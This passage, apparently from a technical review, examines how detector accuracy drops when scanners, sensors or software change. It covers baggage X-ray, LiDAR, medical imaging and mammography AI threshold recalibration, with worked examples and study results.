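The six transfers give a rough minimum for the loss in accuracy. On images from machine 2, Faster R-CNN scores 41.1 after training on machine 3 but only 30.9 after training on machine 1. A detector trained on machine 2 would presumably do at least as well as the better of these. If so, the detector trained on machine 1 loses at least 10 points to the mismatch. By the same reasoning, the loss is at least 11 points from machine 2 to machine 1, and 4 from machine 1 to machine 3. For YOLOv8, the three minimums are 11, 13 and 6 points. Some of this loss may come from differences in the luggage, since Tao's group collected the three sets of images at different times.

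Machines 1 and 2 are thus the worst-matched pair, and a difference in scale may be part of the reason. Cani and colleagues found that 73 percent of labelled objects on machine 1 are large, meaning that they cover more than 96 × 96 pixels, compared with 54 percent on machine 3 and 29 percent on machine 2. If the packages held objects of similar size, the same bottle covers more pixels on machine 1 than on machine 2, either because machine 1 samples more finely or because its software exports larger images.

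Three machines are too few to show that scale causes the losses, and many detectors resize images before processing them, which may remove some of the difference in scale. The effect of scale would still be worth testing, because rescaling an image is far easier than correcting for a changed X-ray spectrum. If rescaling recovered most of the loss, EDS would be weaker evidence about the inconspicuous differences that Tao's group designed it to study.

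### Two baselines for the same experiment

The reported scores for an unadapted Faster R-CNN on EDS are also inconsistent. The detector averages 40.2 in the table of transfers by Heidari and colleagues, but its ten scores in their table of object classes average 49.6. The order of averaging cannot explain the gap, because averaging over the ten classes and then the six transfers gives the same result as averaging in the reverse order. A stricter overlap rule in the table of classes cannot explain it either, since that would make the scores there lower.

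The two rows probably come from different experiments. Heidari and colleagues took the scores of five existing adaptation methods from Tao's paper, and for each method the class and transfer averages differ by at most 0.2 points. The unadapted detector's class scores have one decimal place, like the scores from Tao's paper, but its transfer scores have two. So the class average of 49.6 is most likely Tao's baseline, and the transfer average of 40.2 is probably from a new run by Heidari's group. Their own adapted detector shows a similar gap, averaging 56.4 over the transfers and 62.0 over the classes.

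The size of an improvement on EDS depends on the baseline, so the baseline should be quoted with it. The adaptation method from Tao's group averages 54.8, 15 points above one baseline and 5 above the other. An unadapted YOLOv8 scores almost exactly the same, though the two scores are comparable only if both groups used the same overlap rule.

The choice of detector matters even more in the larger comparison by Cani and colleagues, where the average scores of ten unadapted detectors on EDS range from 41.6 to 65.3. The three lowest scores belong to versions of YOLOv8 with extra modules designed for X-ray images. These modules also lowered scores on datasets without a change of machine, so their weakness is not specific to hardware shift. The best detector, Co-DETR, beats the standard YOLOv8 by 11 points on EDS but by only 1 on HiXray, and it does worse than YOLOv8 on PIDray. Co-DETR may tolerate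 a change of machine better, or it may learn more from a small training set. Distinguishing between these explanations would require scores on the training machine.

An average also hides large differences between objects. In the row that probably comes from Tao's paper, laptops score 87.4 and umbrellas 85.2, but scissors score 26.5 and knives 16.5. Knives are thin and easy to miss on any scanner, so their low score does not prove that changing machines lowers their score the most. But a detector with an average near 50 could still be almost useless for the object that matters most at a checkpoint.

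### Two LiDAR sensors on one car

Richter and colleagues report the scores that EDS lacks. Their car carried two LiDAR models, a finer-resolution Hesai Pandar64P and a coarser Velodyne VLP-32C, which recorded simultaneously on a 7,800-kilometre drive through 33 cities in six European countries. They labelled about 432,000 boxes in 13,100 frames. They trained the same network separately on each sensor's data, starting from identical random weights, and tested both versions on both sensors.

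The paper gives only relative scores. If the detector trained on the finer sensor and tested on the coarser one is set at 100, the others follow from the published percentages:

| | Tested on the finer sensor | Tested on the coarser sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the finer sensor | 125 | 100 |
| Trained on the coarser sensor | about 117 | 106 |

A detector trained on the finer sensor thus loses 25 points when it moves to the coarser one. But a detector trained on the coarser sensor reaches only 106 there, so 19 of the 25 points reflect poorer data and 6 reflect the mismatch between the training sensor and the sensor in use. The paper calls the full 25-point loss the inference gap, because the training data stay the same and the sensor in use changes. Its training gap compares two detectors on the same sensor, so it corresponds to the mismatch.

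In the other direction, the detector trained on the coarser sensor improves from 106 to about 117 when it receives finer data. A detector trained on the finer sensor would have scored 125, so the change of sensor still reduces accuracy, which a comparison of only the first two scores would miss.

The number of laser points on each object helps explain this. On the coarser sensor, the detector trained on that sensor needed an average of 70 points per object to find half of the objects, while the detector trained on the finer sensor needed 98. The extra points from a finer sensor can make up for a mismatch. The inference gap was also largest in the areas around the car where the finer sensors supplied the most extra points, while the training gap was about the same everywhere.

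The two sensor models alternated in position on the roof, so their views of the scene differed a little, and the results come from a single network design. Still, this is probably the most trustworthy measurement of the group for real hardware, and it shows an accuracy loss of only 6 or 7 percent from sensor mismatch.

### Six simulated sensors

The simulated dataset covers larger differences between sensors. Fang and colleagues combined scans of real streets with computer models of vehicles and people, then calculated where the laser beams of each sensor would land. This gave 14,000 frames for each of six sensors, with the same objects in the same places and the same labels. The detectors they tested are now several years old, so the absolute scores are mainly of historical interest. These are the mAP scores of one of them, CenterPoint, for four sensors:

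| Trained on | Tested on 64 beams | 40 beams | 32 beams | 16 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 78.0 | 76.9 | 41.9 | 27.7 |
| 40 beams | 77.5 | 77.2 | 42.1 | 29.3 |
| 32 beams | 51.2 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 43.8 |
| 16 beams | 17.4 | 26.1 | 48.7 | 47.6 |

A detector trained on 64 beams loses 36 points on the 32-beam sensor, about 21 because the data is poorer and 15 because of the mismatch. On 16 beams it loses 50 points, 20 of them because of the mismatch. Both mismatch losses are much larger than the one on the real car, even in relative terms. Part of the reason may be that the car carried several sensors of each model, which made the coarser data denser. The detectors were also different, and the simulation may exaggerate or leave out some effects.

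The number of beams is a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost. Mismatch between the 64-beam and 40-beam sensors accounts for at most half a point in either direction, which Fang and colleagues explain by the similar vertical angles over which the two sensors distribute their beams. Moving from 40 to 32 beams removes only eight beams, but it changes that distribution, and the loss from mismatch is 15 points.

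The paper also concludes that detectors trained on coarse data do about as well on fine data, but not the reverse. This is roughly true when moving from 32 to 64 beams, where the score falls from 56.9 to 51.2. It is not true when moving from 16 to 64 beams, where the score falls from 47.6 to 17.4 even though the new sensor is far better. A detector trained on 64 beams would reach 78.0 on the same scenes, so the mismatch lowers the score by about 61 points. More detailed data therefore help an existing detector only up to a point, beyond which objects may look so different from the training examples that the detector no longer recognises them.

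### Scanners from different makers in hospitals

*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* uses seven public collections of MRI, CT and X-ray images. For each collection, the researchers divided the images by scanner manufacturer, trained a network on one group and tested it on both groups, so the study includes scores on the training machines. No patient was scanned on both manufacturers' machines. The researchers repeated every experiment ten times with different random divisions of the patients. The score is AUC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

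| Images and task | Maker of the training scanner | AUC, same maker | AUC, other maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, prostate tumour | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.505 |
| MRI, prostate tumour | Others | 0.692 | 0.657 |
| MRI, breast cancer stage | GE | 0.836 | 0.764 |
| MRI, breast cancer stage | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.796 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | Maker 3 | 0.898 | 0.880 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | Maker 5 | 0.917 | 0.801 |
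| CT, lung nodule | GE | 0.932 | 0.900 |
| CT, lung nodule | Others | 0.943 | 0.895 |
| CT, head and neck tumour | GE | 0.942 | 0.924 |
| CT, head and neck tumour | Others | 0.943 | 0.928 |

The average loss was 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. The MRI figure is high because of one result, the prostate network from Siemens scanners, which did no better than guessing. Without it, the average loss for MRI would be 0.034, about half that for X-ray. The X-ray figure comes from a single collection of chest images, so these results do not establish whether MRI or X-ray is more sensitive. The evidence that CT is less sensitive than both is somewhat stronger because it comes from four collections.

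The prostate result also shows why the third score matters. A network trained on images from the other makers' scanners scored only 0.692 on such images, so about 0.10 of the 0.286 loss is due to harder images or patients, and 0.19 to the mismatch. The breast images show the opposite effect. The network trained on Siemens images seems to lose nothing on GE images, scoring 0.796 there against 0.791 on Siemens images. But a network trained on GE images scored 0.836 on them, so the mismatch still lowered the score by 0.04.

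The table leaves out two CT tasks. In the first, a network trained to find kidney tumours on scans from makers other than Siemens scored 0.763 on Siemens scans, down from 0.819. This was the largest loss in CT. In the second, networks predicted whether a throat tumour was linked to a virus, and they did very slightly better on the other maker's scanners. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the networks scored only about 0.74 to begin with, and their results varied by 0.05 to 0.13 between runs, much more than between scanners.

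A detector can get much worse in practice even if its AUC barely drops. If a software upgrade raised all of a mammography detector's scores by the same amount, its AUC would stay the same, but it would flag more women at its old threshold. Such a shift would also leave mAP for a single class of object unchanged, because both metrics depend on the order of the scores, not on the alarm threshold.

### New phones, new people and nearly three years

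Platte and colleagues studied how a model that locates a phone underground would hold up in long-term use. In an old silver mine in Germany, two people walked the galleries with three iPhones of different generations, fixed in one bracket so that they recorded the same walk in the same position. The models had to recognise 95 classes, most of them a combination of a gallery section and a walking direction. The score is precision, averaged over the classes.

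The team tested 112 model configurations in three ways. Median precision was 0.992 when the recordings were split at random, 0.797 on a phone that supplied no training data, and 0.532 on an unseen phone carried by an unseen person. When the loss is calculated separately for each configuration, the median loss is 0.14 for the new phone and 0.41 for the new phone and person together.

The loss of 0.14 probably overstates the effect of the phone. The models work on short stretches of recording that can overlap by more than 99 percent, so dividing them at random puts near-copies of the test data into the training set and inflates the starting score. The best model for each test did much better, scoring 0.997 on the random division and 0.954 on the new phone.

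The loss also depended on the models' inputs, even with the same hardware. Adding the phone's orientation to the three components of the magnetic field improved precision by 0.17 on the random division, because it helped the models recognise recordings they had trained on, but reduced precision by 0.09 on an unseen phone.

A second mine showed a similar pattern, with best scores of 0.999, 0.826 and 0.611. But each person there always carried the same phones, so some of the drop on a new phone may come from the change of person. Another configuration had scored high on an unseen phone, at 0.825, but when it was trained repeatedly, its median score was only 0.648. Platte and colleagues could not determine whether chance in training or an unrecorded difference in the test caused the gap, which is a reason to distrust any drop calculated from a single training run.

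The team returned to the silver mine after 34 months with a newer phone, carried by the person whose recordings had been used only for testing. With the best set of inputs, median precision had been 0.656 for this combination of unseen phone and person. On the return visit, it was 0.187 over all 95 classes, an apparent loss of 47 percentage points. Half of that loss was unrelated to the sensor, because 53 of the classes belonged to parts of the mine that were no longer accessible. Over the remaining 42 classes, precision was 0.422.

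Any real change accounts for at most the other 23 points. The original markers had disappeared, so the team reconstructed their positions from plans, and some correct answers were probably counted as wrong. Accepting a neighbouring section as correct recovers 21 of the 23 points, although random guesses would gain about half as much from this rule.

Any real change that remains could come from the magnetic field or the new phone. The local field variations that identify a place range from about −0.7 to 1.2 microtesla, and the new phone's noise on one axis is 0.45 microtesla, so Platte and colleagues do not rule out a device effect. The experiment can't measure wear because the later recordings came from a new phone rather than one of the originals after three years of use.

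### Which hardware differences cost most

The largest losses from mismatch occur when a new sensor samples the scene in a different pattern. In the simulated LiDAR data, the loss ranged from 4 points between 32 and 16 beams to 61 points in the move from 16 to 64. The pixel sizes in EDS suggest that sampling may also matter for baggage scanners, where a detector loses at least 10 points between the worst-matched pair of machines if the packages were comparable. By contrast, in the real LiDAR experiment, most of the loss came from the coarser sensor's poorer data. Retraining may therefore not restore the old accuracy after a move to cheaper hardware.

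The accuracy loss is close to zero between sensors with similar sampling patterns, such as the simulated 64-beam and 40-beam LiDAR, and small in most of the CT comparisons. It is less predictable in MRI and ordinary X-ray imaging. For example, one prostate network became useless on another maker's scanners, but a network trained on that maker's scanners and tested on the first maker's lost only 0.035 in AUC.

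None of these studies separately measures how much accuracy a detector loses as its own scanner ages. EDS mixes wear with differences between makes, the simulated sensors do not age, and the other experiments compare different models or makers.

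## Can resetting the alarm threshold cure the problem?

Many detectors give each case a score and raise an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. If a new machine or a software upgrade moves all the scores up or down, the old threshold is wrong, and the simplest remedy is to move it too. This works only if the detector can still rank the cases correctly. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where several programmes have tried it.

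### A worked example

Suppose a mammography detector's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for healthy women and 2 for women with cancer, and a standard deviation of 1 for both groups. With a threshold of 1.645, the detector flags 5 percent of healthy women (the false alarm rate) and 64 percent of women with cancer (the sensitivity). Because the distributions overlap, changing the threshold improves one rate at the expense of the other.

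The difference between the scores of a random woman with cancer and a random healthy woman has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

AUC = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Now a new machine adds 0.7 to every score. At the old threshold, false alarms rise to 17 percent and sensitivity to 85 percent, but the AUC stays at 0.92. Raising the threshold by 0.7 restores the old false alarm rate and sensitivity exactly.

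The outcome is different if the new machine adds noise. Suppose it leaves the averages unchanged but adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The standard deviation of both distributions rises to √2, and some healthy women now score higher than women with cancer who used to rank above them.

| Machine | Threshold | False alarms | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
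| Old machine | 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| New machine adds 0.7 | 1.645 | 17% | 85% | 0.92 |
| New machine adds 0.7 | 2.345 | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| New machine adds noise | 1.645 | 12% | 60% | 0.84 |
| New machine adds noise | 2.326 | 5% | 41% | 0.84 |

On the noisier machine, a new threshold can restore the clinic's old false alarm rate, with a sensitivity of 41 percent, or its old sensitivity, with a false alarm rate of 14 percent, but not both. If the shift is uneven, for example because the new machine raises scores more for women with dense breasts than for other women, no single threshold will suit both groups. A new threshold also can't recover the mAP that detectors lose between baggage scanners, because mAP, like AUC, doesn't depend on the threshold.

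Among 10,000 women, 80 of them with cancer, the rise in sensitivity from 64 to 85 percent would mean 17 more cancers found but about 1,200 more healthy women flagged. The clinic could have got the same result on the old machine by lowering the threshold. A shift in the other direction is more dangerous. If the new machine subtracted 0.7, false alarms would drop to 1 percent and sensitivity to 37 percent, and staff might notice only that the detector was flagging fewer women.

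### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

The clearest real case comes from Scotland. In 2023, a team from the University of Aberdeen and NHS Grampian, the regional health service, published a test of a commercial detector called Mia. In British screening, two people read each mammogram and, in many centres, a third settles disagreements. The recall rate is the share of screened women called back for further tests.

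The team ran Mia on the mammograms of 55,916 women from a three-year screening cycle. All five mammography machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Mia's developer, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had calibrated it for several machines, including an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

At the threshold Kheiron had preset for Mia, 0.1117 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system would have recalled 47.7 percent of the women, compared with the 5.0 percent recalled by human readers. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but the threshold was badly placed. In the University of Aberdeen's press release about the study, *Grampian team pioneers breast screening Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the consultant radiologist Gerald Lip said Mia was at first "too sensitive".

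Kheiron then received part of the data, with confirmed diagnoses, to choose a local threshold. Its first choice, 0.2938, revealed a second problem. On four of the five machines, Mia's recall rate jumped on a particular date and stayed high, although Mia itself had not changed. The image headers showed that the jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate roughly tripled, from between 8.3 and 13.2 percent with the old version to between 23.8 and 38.6 percent with the new one.

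This is strong evidence of a hardware shift. The four machines received the upgrade at different times, so a change in the women screened could explain the result only if it happened at each machine just as its software changed. It would also have had to happen without a matching change in the first human reader's false alarm rate, which fell from 4.9 to 4.4 percent. The original recall rate of 47.7 percent is harder to explain, because the machine model, its software and the population may all have differed from those in the data used to set the preset threshold.

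The upgrade's effect on the images is also uncertain. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a change in sharpness that was barely visible to people. But it gives the new version as 1.10.0.412, which conflicts with the Aberdeen team's account. It also lists a higher X-ray dose for small breasts among that version's changes, so if the audit is right, sharpness may not have been the only difference.

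Kheiron finally set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. The team tested them on the 45,444 women whose data Kheiron had not used for this purpose:

| Reader | Recall rate | Cancers flagged, of 303 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 98.3% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 | 91.4% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 86.1% |

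The new thresholds would have spared about 16,000 women a recall, but Mia would have flagged 21 fewer cancers. That count includes only cancers that routine screening found. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds.

A recall rate of 13.0 percent is still well above the human reader's. The remaining gap could be caused by the machines in a way that no threshold can correct, or it could reflect how well Mia performs on any machine. Results from other machines help distinguish between these explanations.

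### The same detector on four makers' machines

Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) seem to contradict the Aberdeen result in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*. They analysed 275,900 screening examinations from three centres in England and one in Hungary and concluded that performance held across machines from Hologic, GE, Siemens and IMS Giotto. Both studies used the Mia detector, version 2.0 in this one and 2.0.1 in Aberdeen.

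Of this study's 15 authors, 11 were current or former Kheiron employees and two were paid consultants. An outside research organisation did the main statistical analysis, which gives some protection against bias. The Aberdeen study also had two authors from Kheiron, but the academic members of its team analysed the results in a secure system that the company could not access.

The two results are compatible. Sharma and colleagues used thresholds that Kheiron had set in advance on other patients' data, and Kheiron had already calibrated Mia for a range of machines. Their study therefore shows that Mia can work on four makers' machines with suitable thresholds, but not that a threshold will suit a machine model or software version that Kheiron has not yet seen.

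Their main comparison also makes differences between machines harder to see. It simulates double reading with Mia as the second reader and a human settling any disagreement between Mia and the first reader. Many of Mia's false alarms therefore take up staff time without leading to a recall. In the simulation, the share of examinations that needed a human to settle a disagreement rose from 3.3 to 12.3 percent. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports the same filtering with real readers and a detector made by Google. The first reader or the detector flagged 11.8 percent of the women without cancer, but only 3.2 percent were still flagged after human readers had settled the cases.

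Mia's results when working alone are more informative. At the three English centres, each using a different maker's machines, its false alarm rate was between 10.1 and 10.8 percent and its sensitivity was between 76.9 and 79.9 percent, counting interval cancers. The Hungarian centre had fewer false alarms, but it was the only one with IMS Giotto machines, so it is unclear whether the machines or the population caused the difference.

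These figures suggest that the new thresholds in Aberdeen recovered most of the performance lost because of the machines. Mia's false alarm rate there ended at 12.4 percent, about two points higher than at the English centres. It flagged 91.4 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 88.2 percent across all centres in the study by Sharma and colleagues. Most of the gap between Mia and the human reader therefore seems to come from Mia itself.

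A shared threshold can also produce different error rates on different machines when a detector's AUC is stable. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* reports an AUC of 0.93 on Siemens machines and 0.92 on another maker's. At the same threshold, sensitivity was 90.1 percent on the Siemens machines and 81.8 percent on the others, and the false alarm rate was 13.6 and 10.3 percent, respectively.

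### Three machines in Switzerland

Resetting the threshold worked less well in a Swiss programme. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran the commercial detector ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from six sites and three machine models. They compared one shared threshold with a separate threshold for each machine model. They chose each threshold to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity, where specificity is the share of healthy women whom the detector doesn't flag.

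| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all women (0–100) | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| Shared threshold | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| False alarms | 23.1% | 4.6% | 22.4% |
| Separate thresholds | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| False alarms | 12.4% | 8.0% | 16.9% |
| Sensitivity of human double reading | 83.8% | 94.3% | 95.2% |

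Separate thresholds reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6 to 12.7 percent and slightly raised the number of cancers found. But on the Philips machine, the detector still flagged only 27 of 35 cancers, while the human readers caught 33.

The low Philips scores probably come from the machine rather than the women. After Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, family history, previous surgery and whether it was a woman's first screening, the average score was still about 6 on the Philips machine and about 16 on the other two. A lower cancer rate doesn't explain the gap either, because human readers found more cancers per 1,000 women on the Philips machine than on either of the others. But each site used only one machine at a time, so differences in how staff positioned the women could also have contributed. Blum and colleagues suspect that the detector was trained on few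 Philips images. According to an executive of its maker, iCAD, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

Blum and colleagues suggest that a programme might have to stop using a detector on some machines. That is a sensible precaution, but they have not proved that changing the threshold can't solve the Philips problem. With only 35 cancers, the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 60 to 90 percent. Their method of choosing thresholds also gave the Philips machine the lowest false alarm rate of the three, and a threshold below 16 might have caught more cancers with an acceptable number of false alarms. However, the team chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, which usually makes the results look better than they would be on new women.

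### Google's system in London

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Google's detector first on old mammograms from 115,973 women and then live at 12 London sites, where it processed 9,266 new cases without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had chosen a threshold for each of the two screening services involved, using data from about 2016.

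After about two weeks in late 2023, the detector's recall rates were far above those of the first human reader, so the team raised the thresholds to keep the detector's rates within two percentage points of the reader's.

| | Detector, first threshold | Human reader, same period | Detector, new threshold | Human reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
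| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The new threshold met the target at the first service but missed it by more than three points at the second. The detector ranked cases equally well in the old and new data, with an AUC of 0.98 for individual breasts in both.

This design cannot separate the effects of the machines from those of the population. In the years between the two datasets, the services had introduced newer machines and the human readers had become more selective. The mix of cases also varied from week to week, and cancer was more common after the threshold change than before.

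The older data give some evidence that the machines mattered. The detector recalled 10.9 percent of women examined on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, but 6.3 percent of those examined on the older Lorad Selenia, which had supplied 94 percent of the images from these two models. The newer model also caused trouble for Mia in Aberdeen. Differences between the women are unlikely to explain why two detectors from different companies both flagged too many women on the same model. Still, the Google study compares different women on each model, so it is weaker evidence than the upgrades in Aberdeen, whose dates are known.

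### Adjusting the scores without diagnoses

A clinic that has just changed machines has many new scores but few confirmed diagnoses. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a correction that uses only the scores. It finds each new score's percentile among recent scores from the same machine, then replaces the score with the one at that percentile in a reference set from the original machine. For example, a score at the 95th percentile on the new machine becomes the score at the 95th percentile on the old one, so the threshold can stay the same.

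The team, which included Kheiron staff, trained its own detector and set its threshold on Hologic images. On IMS Giotto images, the adjustment raised the sum of sensitivity and specificity from about 130 to 165 percent. On Siemens and GE images, it restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms but hardly changed the sum. Images from about 250 women screened on the new machine were enough for good results, and many screening sites see 500 women within days.

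Matching percentiles cannot change the order of the scores, so it has the same limit as a new threshold. It also requires cancer to be about equally common in both sets of data. In the worked example, suppose the machine stays the same but the share of women with cancer rises from 0.8 to 10 percent, as it might if a clinic started to examine women with symptoms. Matching the percentiles would correct for the additional cancers' high scores as if the machine had caused them. This would have the same effect as raising the threshold from 1.645 to about 2.2, and sensitivity would fall from 64 to 42 percent.

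Setting a threshold by recall rate alone, as the Google team had to do in the live phase, carries a similar risk. With the noisy machine in the example, a clinic could bring its recall rate back to normal and still have a sensitivity of only 41 percent, a loss it could not detect from the recall rate.

### What a separate threshold for each machine requires

Checking sensitivity takes far more data than setting a recall rate. In a sample of 500 women with a true recall rate of 5 percent, the measured rate will usually be within two percentage points of the true one. But at Aberdeen's rate of 8 cancers per 1,000 women, that sample would include only about four cancers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening. They put this at 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but Aberdeen would need 19,000 to 25,000,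 at least a year of screening on all five of its machines. The Aberdeen team had so few post-upgrade cancers that it gave Kheiron 35 additional cases to stabilise the second threshold.

Interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, take even longer to count because women in Britain attend screening every three years. The machine may receive another upgrade before a clinic knows how many cancers a threshold has missed.

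A detector could also need many thresholds. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography machines between January 2023 and February 2024. They found seven models, each with two to seven software versions, making 36 combinations in all. Many of these had several image-processing settings, and the dose on Siemens machines ranged from 80 to 150 percent of the standard. Some of these differences probably don't affect a detector's scores, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The audit team thinks a typical centre could gather enough labelled local cases to adjust a threshold, but not to retrain a detector.

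Separate thresholds can confuse readers who see the scores. In the Swiss programme, a score of 28 was typical of a cancer on the Philips machine but would not have triggered an alarm on the other two. Percentile matching avoids this by putting scores from all the machines on a common scale.

Resetting the threshold also depends on someone noticing that the machine has changed. When Mia went into live use in Aberdeen in 2023, the team avoided this problem by pausing all hardware and software changes to the mammography machines. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kheiron had advised a new calibration beforehand, but time and governance rules did not allow it, so the team used thresholds from the earlier data. Mia flagged 14.6 percent of the women, up from 13.0 percent in the first study,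 which could be natural variation or the effect of a software change before the pause began. The study lasted about seven months, but a permanent screening service could hardly postpone repairs and upgrades to keep a threshold valid.

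## Why do people and routine checks miss the shift?

The Aberdeen researchers found the effect of the mammography upgrade by plotting the detector's monthly recall rate for each machine. Without such a plot, a clinic or checkpoint relies on staff who look at the images, on confirmed errors and on summary figures for the whole site, and all three can miss a hardware shift.

### Differences that people see but discount

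Human vision adjusts to the overall brightness and tint of a scene, so a sheet of paper looks white both in daylight and under a lamp. Someone examining an X-ray or a tissue slide also looks for shapes, which a faint change in grain or sharpness doesn't alter. A network computes its output from the pixel values, so a small change in tone or texture across the whole image can alter the result.

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, scanned 384 slides of breast tumours on five machines and ran the images through 14 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. Some of the scanners produce visibly different colours, but a pathologist can disregard this because the cells keep their shapes. The encoders were more affected by the change of scanner. For each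 slide scanned on a Grundium Ocus20, the team looked for the most similar encoding among the scans from a Philips machine. The best match was the same slide only 25.8 percent of the time with the encoder Phikon-v2, compared with 81.8 percent with CONCHv1.5.

Two of the five scanners were separate units of one Hamamatsu model, and people can't tell their images apart. With every encoder, nearly all slides matched correctly between the two units, but one encoder, Virchow, placed the two sets of slides slightly apart. Evidence on how much units of the same model differ is rare, and this result suggests that the difference is small but not always zero.

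### Solar panels from three production lines

Chen and colleagues collected 16,323 electroluminescence images of solar panels from three production lines and measured how the images differed between lines. People barely notice this difference. To make such an image, a manufacturer runs a current through the panel and photographs its faint glow, in which cracks and broken contacts look dark. For comparison, the team used 7,552 infrared images that drones had taken of installed panels from heights of 28, 35, 47 and 60 metres. The difference between heights is obvious, because the panels look smaller as the drone climbs.

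The team compared the domains using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions P and Q differ. It compares each of them with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The sums run over all possible values, such as brightness levels. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical. If they don't overlap at all, it is 1 with base-2 logarithms and 0.69 with natural logarithms.

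The divergence was 0.55 between production lines 1 and 2, 0.62 between lines 1 and 3, and 0.36 between lines 2 and 3. It was only 0.25 to 0.29 between the lowest drone height and the other three. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm or which image property the distributions describe, so the values are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

A barely visible difference can produce a large divergence because divergence depends on how much the distributions overlap, not on how far apart they are. If two cameras photograph a blank grey card and one records every pixel as 100 out of 255 while the other records 102, a person would see the same grey. But the two distributions have no value in common, so their divergence is at its maximum. Two aerial photographs with the same mix of light and dark pixels would have a divergence of zero, even if one showed the panels at half the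 size.

The production lines differ in more than hardware. The images from line 1 measure 384 × 384 pixels and date from September 2020, while those from line 3 measure 700 × 668 pixels and date from October 2021. The mix of defects also varies between lines. Chen and colleagues list raw materials and changes in the manufacturing process among the possible causes of the shift. Their results show that people can overlook a large statistical difference, but do not establish that the cameras caused it.

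The divergence also poorly predicts how much accuracy a detector loses. The next table shows mAP for YOLOv8 and the team's own detector, GDDS. The team trained both on images from line 1 for the first three rows and on images from 28 metres for the rest.

| Test images | Divergence from training domain | YOLOv8 | GDDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | – | 88.3 | 91.2 |
| Line 2 | 0.55 | 76.0 | 82.3 |
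| Line 3 | 0.62 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| 28 metres | – | 79.2 | 92.8 |
| 35 metres | 0.25 | 71.3 | 82.7 |
| 47 metres | 0.25 | 66.0 | 77.2 |
| 60 metres | 0.29 | 51.1 | 69.2 |

YOLOv8 loses 13 points on line 3, where the divergence is 0.62, but 28 points at 60 metres, where the divergence is only 0.29. Part of the loss at 60 metres is probably due to poorer data, since small panels show less detail, but the study has no detector trained at that height to confirm this. The loss also depends on the detector. YOLOF, another standard detector, falls from 86.0 on line 1 to 30.3 on line 3, a far greater loss than YOLOv8's from the same shift.

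GDDS (Gather and Distribute Domain-shift Suppression Network) is a modified YOLOv8 that needs no images from the new line. Its extra network levels combine fine detail with a wider view of the panel. Another module resizes the features from different levels to a common size, merges them and feeds the result back into every level. The usual training penalty for a misplaced box depends heavily on the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, and for a tiny defect an error of a few pixels can remove all overlap. GDDS therefore also treats the two boxes as bell-shaped distributions and measures the distance between them, which changes more smoothly.

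GDDS scores about 3 points higher than YOLOv8 on line 1, 6 on line 2 and 5 on line 3. Roughly half of its advantage on the new lines therefore comes from being a better detector in general, and the rest may come from tolerating the shift better. The extra network levels account for most of the gain on the new lines. The team also compared settings for the box penalty on lines 2 and 3, so the final scores there may be slightly too high.

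### Missing labels, mixed averages and slow drift

Confirmed errors would reveal a loss of accuracy directly, but confirming them requires true labels. In breast screening, some missed cancers are found only years later. At a baggage checkpoint, many errors go undiscovered because staff have little reason to open a bag that raised no alarm. Suppose travellers carry 100 knives a month, and the detector's sensitivity falls from 80 to 50 percent after a change of scanner. Staff now find 50 knives instead of 80. From that count alone, they can't tell whether the detector has become worse or travellers are carrying fewer knives.

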